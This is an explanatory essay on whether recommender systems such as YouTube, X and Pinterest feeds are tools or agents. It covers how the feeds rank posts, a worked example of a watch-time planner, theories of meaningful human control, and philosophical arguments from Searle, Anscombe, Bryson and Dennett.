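# Algorithmic Systems as Agents or Tools, and What the Difference Means for Human Control

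## How recommender systems work, and what "tool", "agent" and "control" mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user. Recommender systems produce the feeds of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X, as well as the film suggestions on Netflix and product suggestions on Amazon. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, social media platforms first showed people posts from the accounts they subscribed to, then added posts those accounts chose to pass on, and now increasingly show whatever an algorithm predicts a user will respond to.

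People disagree about whether a recommender system is a tool, an agent or neither. Those who call it a tool think its purposes all belong to the company that runs it or the person who scrolls. Those who call it an agent think it pursues a goal, such as watch time. People have the same disagreement about other machine-learning systems, including language models that carry out long tasks alone. They disagree partly about how the software works and partly because different fields use words such as "agent" differently.

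### How a feed is made

A platform cannot run its best model on every item in its catalogue, because users would wait too long. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual solution, a cascade of models that get slower and more accurate as the list gets shorter. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from about a billion items. A fast pre-ranking model cuts these to hundreds, and a final model ranks them using much richer information about each item. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds. The ByteDance team has since merged its separate models into one, but that model still works through the same three stages.

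The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed shows the later steps in more detail. Candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform that a model matches to the user's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. Next, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) reads the user's history and estimates the probability of fifteen possible responses to each post. They include liking it, replying, reposting, watching the video, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

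score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, the highest-scoring posts become the feed.

The weights strongly affect the ranking. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, a post with a 2% chance of a reply outranks one with a 15% chance of a like. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook staff set such weights by hand, while a learned model estimated the probabilities.

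A recommender system is trained to increase some quantity, which engineers call its objective. YouTube's objective is expected watch time. Until 2012 it was click rate, and the site filled up with misleading thumbnails. Companies also have other goals, such as revenue and whether people come back next month, but these give almost no guidance on which post to show someone now. Companies use engagement (clicks, likes, minutes watched) as a substitute because they can measure it for every item they show.

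A typical system predicts engagement from how similar users responded to similar posts. Its main input is past behaviour, which is plentiful. By the same essay's calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems are much better at finding what will appeal to a large audience or a particular niche.

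A recommender learns partly from behaviour that its own earlier versions prompted. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers at Google and YouTube, describes a system that logs what it displayed and how users responded. Engineers periodically train a new model on the log, and the new model then goes into service and generates the next log. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that users' choices shape the training data, and the trained models then influence users' choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this loop formally. A function R(u, i, t) gives the relevance of item i to user u at time t, and the recommender displays the k items with the highest values. Users sometimes choose from that list and sometimes independently of it, and retraining on both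 kinds of choice changes R.

### The next response and the long run

Most rankers estimate only the user's immediate response to an item. Ie and colleagues call such systems "myopic". The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, often to maximise the total reward over many steps. The two approaches can lead to very different results.

Suppose a platform has only calm videos and angry videos, and a user is always in one of two states, N or H. The table gives the minutes the user watches.

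| User's state | Calm video | Angry video |
|---|---|---|
| N | 10 minutes | 8 minutes, and the user moves to H |
| H | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

The user starts in N, and there are five rounds. A one-step ranker compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows a calm video. The user stays in N, so the ranker makes the same choice every round, for a total of 50 minutes. A planner, meaning a system that maximises total minutes over all the rounds, shows an angry video first. The user watches for only 8 minutes in that round but moves to H, where four more angry videos bring the total to 8 + 4 × 20 = 88 minutes.

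The planner gets fewer minutes if it delays. If it shows one calm video before it switches, it ends with 10 + 8 + 3 × 20 = 78. It prefers the calm video in N only when one round remains, because there is no later round to make up the two lost minutes. Such systems usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. Here the angry route beats the calm one as soon as γ exceeds about one sixth, so even a planner that discounts later rewards heavily can choose it.

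The two systems behave alike in H, because 20 is more than 4 over any horizon. They differ in whether they move the user there. Both count only minutes, so the totals don't show whether the user would, on reflection, prefer the 50 minutes or the 88. The table is also invented, so it is not evidence about whether feeds really change people in this way.

Real planners are less transparent than this one. Ie and colleagues built theirs by changing what an existing YouTube ranker learned to predict. The training label for a clicked video had been the immediate engagement, to which they added the predicted long-term engagement from the recommendations on the user's next visit. Repeated training on these labels gives a video credit for the engagement that tends to follow it. In a three-week live test on a small share of YouTube's users, the new model produced sessions with more engagement time than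 the production system.

When this model serves a page, it sorts videos by a score, as its predecessor did. It doesn't look ahead at that point, because the score already includes an estimate of what will happen later. Such a system can learn only from what its logs contain. In the two-state example, it would never discover H unless some users in N had already watched an angry video, perhaps because the platform shows a few items at random.

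Long-run objectives have since become more common, though often without a planner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's approach. The ideal objective is the discounted sum, over time, of a reward that equals 1 if the user returns within a set period and 0 otherwise. Training on it directly is hard because returns are rare and delayed, and it is unclear which earlier recommendation led to them. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible actions.

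The Pinterest team therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return, and found that saving images and moving from one related image to the next both did. Light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict return at first, but the association became negative once the team adjusted for how much each user had seen. The team added rewards for the useful signals and a penalty for very brief views, then fed the result to ordinary ranking models. The team had chosen these signals from correlational evidence, but live experiments then showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest deployed the method in its home feed, search and notifications.

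The line between ranker and planner blurs when the ranker's label covers more than one video. The one-step ranker in the example could be trained to predict the minutes watched over the next two videos instead of one. If the logs contain users who watched two angry videos in a row, it will learn to predict 28 minutes for an angry video in N and 20 for a calm one followed by another calm one. It will then make the same choice as the planner, although nobody trained it by reinforcement learning.

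Conversely, some prominent systems use reinforcement learning without any long horizon, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Russian internet company VK, points out. Its main example is OneRec, a recommender that generates its suggestions with a single model. OneRec's rewards come from an existing ranker, so training brings the model into agreement with that ranker and does not optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues instead trained a music recommender on the reward of whole listening sessions. They also tried a version that simulates the listener's future responses before it picks a track, which is planning in the full sense. They estimate that both raised long-run reward, but they tested on recorded data and a model of listeners, with no live users. The name of the training method therefore doesn't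 show whether a feed plans, and one has to check what its rewards measure and over what period.

### Two senses of "agent"

Artificial intelligence textbooks use "agent" for something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the two standard definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook introduces reinforcement learning, call the agent the "learner and decision maker" and everything outside it the environment.

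The planner fits both definitions. It perceives the user's history, its actions are the videos it recommends, and its performance measure is minutes watched. This way of drawing the boundary makes the user part of the environment. The one-step ranker also fits Russell and Norvig's definition, with a performance measure that covers a single round. Neither definition requires understanding, awareness or a point of view.

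Philosophers of action usually require more of an agent, namely that it acts for reasons. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe, who tied intentional action to "practical knowledge", the knowledge people have of their own actions in performing them. Someone filling a kettle can answer "Why are you doing that?" with "To make tea", which gives the aim that guided the action. *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, by Crook, lists several further requirements from other philosophers: beliefs and intentions for Donald Davidson, plans for Michael Bratman, and the capacity to reflect on one's own desires for Harry Frankfurt.

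The planner does badly on this test. An engineer can explain why it showed the angry video by pointing to the numbers 88 and 78. The planner has those numbers, but it has no information about what they are for and cannot weigh them against anything else. The test is harder to apply to language models because they will produce a reason on request, and finding out whether that reason had anything to do with what they did takes further work.

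Much of the dispute over whether algorithms are agents mixes these two senses. When an engineer calls the planner an agent and a philosopher denies it, both can be right, because the engineer means that it selects actions to maximise a quantity and the philosopher means that it has no reasons of its own. It is a mistake to show that a system is an agent in the textbook sense and then draw a conclusion that requires the philosophical sense, such as that the system deserves blame. Chan and colleagues guard against this by treating agency as a matter of degree and insisting that calling a system agentic takes no responsibility away from the people behind it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that because a feed has no reasons of its own, it cannot pursue an outcome its makers did not foresee.

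Even people who distinguish these senses of agency disagree about whether a system that is good enough at the first kind thereby has the second, or something close to it.

The technology industry has added its own usage. In *The Future is Agentic* (2025), an "agentic" recommender is typically a language model that has a memory and can call on other software, such as product databases. The two-state planner is not agentic in this sense, though it is an agent by the textbooks' definition.

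### Tools and intentionality

A tool is a thing whose purposes are those of the people who make or use it. A hammer is for driving nails because people make and use it for that. Under this definition, a tool can be of any complexity and can behave in ways its owner doesn't expect, as a chainsaw sometimes does. The definition doesn't settle whose purposes count when makers and users want different things. A feed that maximises watch time may be the company's tool more than the viewer's, even though the viewer uses it.

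Under this definition, a tool can also be an agent in the textbook sense. The planner selects actions to maximise minutes because a company wanted minutes. "Tool" and "agent" exclude each other only if an agent must have purposes of its own, and whether a machine can have such purposes depends on a second philosophical term.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a photograph of a bridge is about the bridge. The word is misleading because it has no special connection with intending to act. Fears and memories have intentionality as much as intentions do. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, takes its name from this sense of the word.

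Philosophers often distinguish between original and derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself, and human thought is the usual example. Derived intentionality depends on people's interpretation. A road sign, for example, is about the town ahead only because people read it that way. Anyone who thinks that machines have only derived intentionality will say that the planner's "goal" is a goal only because people interpret it as one.

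The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes matrix factorisation, a recommender technique that became famous through a Netflix competition in the 2000s. It takes a table of who liked which film and calculates a set of hidden attributes that would explain the pattern. Given enough data, some of these attributes correspond to genres such as comedy, but they are identified only by code numbers. No engineer gave the number that tracks comedies that meaning, and no user reads it. Whether the number is about comedy or only rises and falls with it depends on what one thinks it takes for a number to be about something.

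### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might kill and nobody could properly answer for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory with two necessary conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates these conditions for AI systems in general. Both apply to the people and the machine as one system.

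The tracking condition requires the system to respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, a system under meaningful control changes its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change.

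The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system properly understands it, both technically and morally. The system's actions, capabilities and possible effects should all trace back to that understanding. A person who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules does not meet the condition, even if they can reach the brake quickly.

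Being able to turn a system off is therefore far from enough for control in this sense. Facebook could change its ranking formula whenever it liked. In 2018 it introduced a measure of "meaningful social interactions", with the stated goal of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach instead. This was a failure of tracking, because the ranking reflected predicted comments and reshares, as its designers had specified, but not their reason for wanting them.

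Tracing can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. In the two-state example, suppose the engineers know that the planner maximises minutes but don't know that it does so by moving users to H. They built it and can retrain it, yet nobody understands its effects on users. Learned models make this more likely. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls X's published code less transparent than one might assume. Earlier versions revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Now a trained model controls the selection, and its learned numbers could encode a similar preference that someone reading the code would not see.

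### The design question

To address worries about control, engineers could build such systems only as tools, or as agents whose goals people can understand. A tool leaves the purposes with people, which helps with tracking. A comprehensible agent may have goals in some fuller sense, but people can state them correctly and predict what follows from them, which helps with tracing. Both options rule out a system that effectively pursues a goal the people around it cannot identify.

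This question is separate from the question of what present systems are. One person may think that today's feeds are agents and that companies ought to replace them with tools. Another may think that they are tools and that users would be better off with an agent they could understand and argue with. A complete description of how a feed works would not settle their disagreement, but both could use it to work out what a redesign would have to change. Setting γ to zero turns the two-state planner into a one-step ranker, and the user in N gets calm videos again. At Pinterest, the same change would not remove the long-run goal, because that goal is built into the rewards that its ordinary ranking models learn from.

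## The view that algorithmic systems are tools and should be built only as tools

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defends the view that AI is a tool that stays "firmly under human control and subject to human purposes". Margaryan finds two other views in public debate. Some people see AI as a competitor that will displace them, and others see it as a collaborator with agency of its own. The historian Yuval Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan calls this view mistaken and says it is becoming dominant.

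People who take this view usually claim that present systems are tools and that engineers should build only tools. Their philosophical arguments, about what it takes to have a goal or to act, mostly support the first claim, while their practical arguments, about responsibility and what people lose when a machine acts in their place, mostly support the second.

### Searle's argument about symbols

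The best-known philosophical argument comes from John Searle, who was writing about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man might storm out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. If someone asked whether he had eaten it, the program could answer no, although the story did not include that detail. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

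To test this, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese text, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out other symbols, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He has done everything the computer does, and he still doesn't understand a word. The argument has five steps:

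1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person can follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough to understand something, or to have any other state that is about something.
4. Beliefs and goals are about something.
5. So nothing has beliefs or goals merely because it runs the right program.

People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle's explanation is that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we naturally describe them in the terms we use for ourselves. In his view, any intentionality, or aboutness, that a computer seems to have is derived, meaning that it exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it.

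Searle's reasoning applies to the two-state planner, which shows an angry video first because that route leads to 88 minutes of watching instead of 50. The planner compares two numbers and outputs the video attached to the larger one. Engineers read the numbers as minutes, but the planner would do the same thing if they relabelled them as litres of water. On this view, the company, not the planner, wants people to watch for more minutes.

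Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rules and papers, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Another reply, more relevant to recommenders, is that symbols may acquire meaning when a machine has the right connections to the world, as a robot with a camera and legs would. A recommender has some connections, since its inputs come from what people do and its outputs change what they see. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols. By the same reasoning, a log of a billion clicks gives a recommender more numbers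 but no understanding that people produced them. Many philosophers remain unpersuaded, including Daniel Dennett, who denies that even people have the original intentionality that Searle finds missing in machines.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often think. He denied only that a program could be enough for thought by itself. He accepted that an artefact could think if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry.

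This view is also less useful for locating control than it seems. If a computer's apparent goals are in the minds of its programmers and users, we would expect to find someone who has them. But nobody told the film recommender to track comedies, and nobody reads the number it uses to track them. If engineers don't know that their planner moves users into state H, then on this view neither they nor the planner has the goal of moving users there, but the users still end up in H. Searle remarks that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a feed actually shows people videos, and they watch them, whether or not anything in the machine understands what a video is.

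### Knowing what one is doing

A different argument starts from Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, which is the knowledge people have of their own actions without watching themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a man who is moving his arms up and down. Asked why repeatedly, he answers that he is operating a pump, that he is pumping water to a house, and that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally. If he said of one of them, "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not be doing it intentionally, even if he was doing it.

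Defenders of the tool view can argue that a recommender does not act in Anscombe's sense, because it doesn't know what it is doing under any description. It doesn't know that it is showing a video, let alone that it is making someone angry.

Philosophers disagree about whether intentional action requires knowledge. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, doubting that he is succeeding. Davidson held that if the copies come out, the man has made them intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and try again, he may well know that he is making ten, even before all ten exist. If he has only one attempt, they argue, success would be too accidental to be intentional.

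A harder case is that of a man filling one of several cisterns, some of which he knows are broken. He can't know that his cistern is filling, yet he seems to be filling it intentionally. Even philosophers who accept such cases tend to think that action and knowledge are connected in some way. A condition weaker than knowledge would count the man as acting intentionally, since he at least thinks he is filling the cistern, but it would not obviously count a recommender, which has no view about what it is doing.

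People who use a tool can also fail Anscombe's standard. Zhang and Varshney imagine an illustrator who draws a robot and has an AI system add its arm. If a friend asks why the arm has that shading, the illustrator can only answer that this is how the system rendered it. A sailor who can't explain the ship's course can refer the question to the captain, who knows, but Zhang and Varshney argue that the illustrator has nobody to refer it to. If they are right, the system's inability to give and take reasons, which makes it a mere tool, also leaves its user knowing less about what he is doing than he would with a pencil.

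Margaryan uses a more psychological definition, on which an agent acts "with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity". The psychologist Albert Bandura had proposed the same four features. Bandura (2007), in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, explains them as follows:

- Intentionality is forming intentions, along with plans for carrying them out. (This is the everyday sense of the word and not the philosophers' "aboutness".)
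- Forethought is setting goals and anticipating the likely results of one's actions.
- Self-reactiveness is holding oneself to personal standards, and doing what brings satisfaction and a sense of self-worth.
- Self-reflectiveness is examining one's own thoughts, abilities and pursuits, and correcting them.

The two-state planner has a little forethought, since it accepts two fewer minutes now for more later. But it didn't set the goal, and it has nothing like personal standards or self-examination. Margaryan writes only that machines are "currently" not capable of these things, so the claim could become outdated. Language models that carry out long tasks write plans, check their own work and revise it. Someone who denies that this is forethought or self-reflection needs a further reason, and may have to rely on Searle.

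Bandura was also describing people and did not offer the four features as a test for machines. But he objected to theories that treat the mind as a network turning inputs into outputs, because they leave out the person who uses the network for some purpose. A defender of the tool view could say that a recommender is a network of this kind, and that the person using it works at the company that runs it.

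In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) describe the missing ability more precisely. They argue that present systems can work out how to reach a goal but can't consider whether it is worth pursuing. This ability is a better place to draw the line than planning or self-correction, because a system could excel at both and never question its objective. The planner, for example, could look ahead a thousand rounds without considering whether anyone should want the minutes. Ober and Tasioulas don't claim that machines will always lack this ability.

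### Who chose the objective

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that talk of machines as responsible agents does harm even when nobody takes it quite literally. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She is willing to call a robot "an agent, an actor" in the textbook sense, but objects to treating it as a moral agent, which can be blamed for what it does.

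She argues that people are responsible for what robots do because people design, manufacture, own and operate them and set their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots learn. Blaming the robot lets people escape that responsibility. She compares this to blaming the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison on a few "bad apples" among the privates, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that had created their environment.

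A more ordinary example is the unstaffed railway station. It works well until a train misses its scheduled stop early on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. The company has saved on wages, but passengers can now hold it only to the standard of what a machine can do, rather than what a reasonable person could do.

People can evade responsibility for social media feeds in the same way. Saying "the algorithm promoted angry posts" leaves out that Facebook chose to rank posts by predicted comments and reshares, and angry posts got more of both. In her 2026 lecture slides, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson calls AI "a corporate output" that companies often use to blur accountability, though she adds that this isn't inevitable.

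How much the vocabulary matters is an empirical question, and Bryson supports her case more with examples than with measurements. Her slides report a pilot study of a humanoid robot in which people who got more insight into how it worked understood it better and thought it was less autonomous. This suggests that engineers can make a machine look more like the tool it is, but it doesn't show that people who think a machine is autonomous blame its makers less.

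One can also speak of artificial agency without excusing anyone from responsibility, as Chan and colleagues do. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can give weight to what an artificial agent does without making it a legal person.

Bryson's claim that all of a robot's goals come from people also has a gap. Parents bring children into existence and shape what they want, but we don't conclude that the children's goals are the parents'. Bryson could answer that engineers specify far more than parents do. They did specify the planner's objective, but nobody specified the route through H. The engineers may still be responsible for that route because they built the system and put it into service, but this doesn't mean that they chose it or could prevent it.

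### Extending people without standing in for them

There would be a reason to prefer tools even if nobody confused machines with people. Ober and Tasioulas follow Aristotle in holding that a good life consists largely in using one's abilities. Work can offer achievement, which they define as using one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. If a machine does all the work, people may still get the product without the achievement. Ober and Tasioulas would therefore gladly hand over dangerous and degrading jobs, but they object to the systematic replacement of valuable ones. In their usage, an intelligent tool comes in "only after moral ends and means have been set".

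Margaryan finds a similar division of labour in a 1960 paper by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. Licklider suspected that some people would stay in the system mainly to serve the machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has tried to turn the ideal into interface designs that combine high levels of automation and human control.

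In *You Are Not An Algorithm*, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith (2021) argues that people who leave their taste to Spotify or their opinions to a feed give up the freedom to do their own choosing. He describes exercising this freedom as he went through several thousand books that someone had dumped in a disused chicken barn behind his childhood home. He was limited to what was in the heap, but he pulled out whatever caught his eye, including Western novels and a 1969 yearbook of West German forestry. He doubts that any recommender would have paired those two.

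Smith's example is a little unfair to recommender systems. A system that finds someone an obscure record she loves has extended what she can do, much as a good librarian would. Whether it replaces her judgment depends on how much she still chooses for herself, which varies with the design and the person.

Dennett reached the same preference for tools from very different premises. He did not object to taking his own intentional stance towards a machine. He also thought conscious machines were possible, since people are already "robots made of robots made of robots" (*Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Edge). But in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he insisted that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that the law should defend the difference.

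One of Dennett's reasons is that nobody needs artificial colleagues, since the world already has plenty of conscious agents. In the video interview *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he adds that ulterior motives and a drive to exist aren't crucial to an AI's competence, so engineers should leave them out. This argument is more convincing for a system that answers questions than for one that has to pursue a result for days, which needs at least something that works like a purpose.

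He also thought that artificial agents would make poor partners. He once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. This is difficult because a promise is credible only if whoever makes it has something to lose. Locking up a robot would hardly inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. The same invulnerability is convenient in a possession. Bryson wants robots to have continuous backups so that nobody has to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

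Finally, Dennett worried that people would trust these systems too much. He wanted people who work in AI to admit that humanlike touches are false advertising, and he proposed licensing the operators of powerful systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, operators would have to show that they could find the system's gaps and weaknesses.

None of this conflicts with the intentional stance, which is a method of prediction. Dennett set a higher standard for agency. An agent must be able to respond to reasons that others give it, and he thought the systems of 2019 couldn't do this. Even if systems could be agents, it would not follow that anyone should build them.

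### Whose tool a feed is

In the phrase about control and human purposes, Margaryan doesn't specify which humans. Dennett quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1950 that machines "helpless by themselves" could help some people increase their control over everyone else. A perfectly obedient machine would do this best. Ober and Tasioulas likewise say that the "bad actors" who might turn AI into a weapon include those who use it to maximise the time people spend on social media. On their account, a social media feed designed for this purpose is a tool that someone is using on its audience.

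One way to tell whose tool something is would be to ask who can redirect it. The person holding a hammer chooses the nail. A person scrolling through a feed can like, skip, mute and follow, and these actions change what comes next by changing the system's predictions. In the two-state example, a user who regrets an evening of angry videos can skip the next one. This gives the planner better data for predicting minutes watched, but it still maximises minutes watched, and only the company can change that objective.

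Bryson, by contrast, describes a personal assistant whose only motivation comes from its user's goals, and suggests that it could count as an extension of the user's own mind. By that standard, a feed that maximises watch time is an extension of the company. The company's and the user's purposes overlap a good deal, because people mostly watch things they like. They conflict when a user would, on reflection, prefer to watch for 50 minutes in an evening rather than 88, and the feed then serves the company's purpose.

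Owning a tool doesn't guarantee control over it, as Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking formula showed. The company had the power to change the feed, but it also needed to know what effects its changes were having. Governments have some power to change feeds too. Bryson's slides list recommenders among the things that the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses.

Quitting a tool gives users no say over what it does to everyone else, and quitting gets harder as people come to depend on the tool. This limits Smith's view that users can recover their independence at any time by stepping away and relying on their own tastes. The philosopher Alva Noë, in a 2017 essay on New Hampshire Public Radio's site, points out that even car mechanics now rely on diagnostic computers. If the power grid failed, people would be back in the nineteenth century without their ancestors' skills. Noë calls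 this a loss of autonomy, though he adds that people have always depended on technology. Margaryan also warns against becoming too dependent on AI tools. People can therefore have little control over a tool even when it has no purposes of its own.

### From "is a tool" to "should be a tool"

Telling engineers to build only tools would be pointless if software could never be anything else. Searle comes close to this view of programs. If he is right that nobody could create an artificial agent by programming alone, a ban on doing so would forbid nothing.

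The other defenders of tools want a rule because they think people could build systems that are more than tools. Bryson separates the question of what robots are from the question of what people should build. She argues that builders must make robots to which their owners owe nothing, an obligation that makes sense only if builders could also make robots to which owners would owe something. The blog post *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015) argues that people will own whatever they manufacture and that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being to which others have moral obligations, so nobody should manufacture one. This argument doesn't depend on whether present robots are tools.

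Ober and Tasioulas reach a similar conclusion by examining Aristotle's mistaken defence of slavery. Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Because shuttles could not, he persuaded himself that some people were by nature intelligent instruments, though he admitted that observers could not tell them from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that people should not try to build machines with human reason, and that if people did build them, they "could not morally use them as tools". Dennett thought it important to keep AI systems from becoming agents, and expected that this would "take some doing".

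These writers demand that we build only tools because they worry that algorithmic systems might stop being tools, so they need a way to notice if that happens. Searle can't offer a test based on behaviour, since the answers from his room are as good as a native speaker's. Ober and Tasioulas can ask whether a system is able to question its own goals, but a language model will do that on request, just as it will supply reasons, so its words alone are weak evidence.

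Even if software is always a tool, the demand to build it only as a tool can also be about how much a system should resemble a person and whose purposes it should serve. Engineers still decide both. They could keep the two-state planner's full ability to look ahead but have it maximise something the user had chosen instead of minutes. This would make it much more the user's tool without making it any less of an agent in the textbook sense.

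## The view that algorithmic systems are agents and should be made comprehensible

People who regard some algorithmic systems as agents usually start from how we explain their behavior. They see reason to take a machine's goals seriously if the only workable way to predict it is to ask what it is trying to achieve and what information it has. The philosopher Christian List adds that engineers have reason to build systems that such explanations describe accurately. He takes his method from Daniel Dennett, although Dennett wanted people to build only tools.

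### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three methods, which he called stances, that a person playing chess against a computer could use to predict its next move.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a chess computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the electricity from the opponent's keystroke to the printed reply, but a computer has far too many parts for this to be practical. The physical stance is mostly useful for breakdowns. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

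The design stance relies on what the parts are for. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions by hand and reach the same move, if nothing is broken. We take this stance towards a typewriter when we expect the bell to ring near the margin, whatever the bell is made of.

In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. A person playing against one does better to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be, given the goal of winning, the rules, and what the computer "knows", which may include facts about its opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead.

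The same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett thought the choice between them was purely practical. He did not claim in his definition that the computer really had beliefs and desires, and calling them "information" and "goal-specifications" would lead to the same predictions.

Each stance assumes more than the one before. The design stance assumes that the machine works, and the intentional stance also assumes that it works well, so a program with a blind spot in the endgame will surprise an opponent who expects the best move. When a prediction fails, people revise their view of what the system knows or wants before they doubt its rationality, which makes the intentional stance hard to refute. If a feed that supposedly maximises watch time shows someone a dull video, an observer can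 always say that it wanted to learn the user's tastes or bring the user back tomorrow, so the stance deserves credit only for predictions made in advance.

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) apply the same distinction to modern AI. We can explain a simple artefact by its mechanics or design, but they think it is most useful to treat AI systems as rational agents with goals. They add that philosophers strongly disagree about whether such systems really have goals, and that their view is compatible with either answer.

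### Whether human goals are derived too

Searle could accept all of this and reply that the computer's goal of winning exists only in the minds of the people who use it. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) conceded this point about machines but answered that people are in the same position.

His first example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine enters a state that one might translate as "this is a quarter". If a worthless metal disc puts it into that state, it has made a mistake, but only because its owners wanted it to detect quarters. Suppose a company in Panama then chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas, some of which an American mint struck from the same blanks. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and an American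 quarter is a fake.

Dennett's opponents agreed about the drinks machine, but they thought people were different because there is always a fact about what a person means, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dennett therefore asked readers to imagine that they wanted to see the twenty-fifth century and had to hibernate in a capsule until then. They might put the capsule inside a robot that could look for energy and move out of danger. With its owner asleep for 400 years, the robot would have to make its own plans, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots, one of which might even talk it out of its mission.

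If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the same is true of this robot, however sophisticated it is. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" for their genes, and by that description people closely resemble the robot. Evolution produced human brains because they helped genes survive. Dennett concluded that if the robot's goals are derived from its owner's, then human goals are derived from natural selection.

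One could object that the robot's designer had a purpose in mind, whereas natural selection has none. Dennett raised this problem himself, noting that genes "could not be more stupid". He answered that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm, although nothing in the process represented that reason. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, questions whether this account is biologically plausible. A defender of Searle could also argue that if nobody meant anything by producing us, our thoughts could not have borrowed their meaning from anyone.

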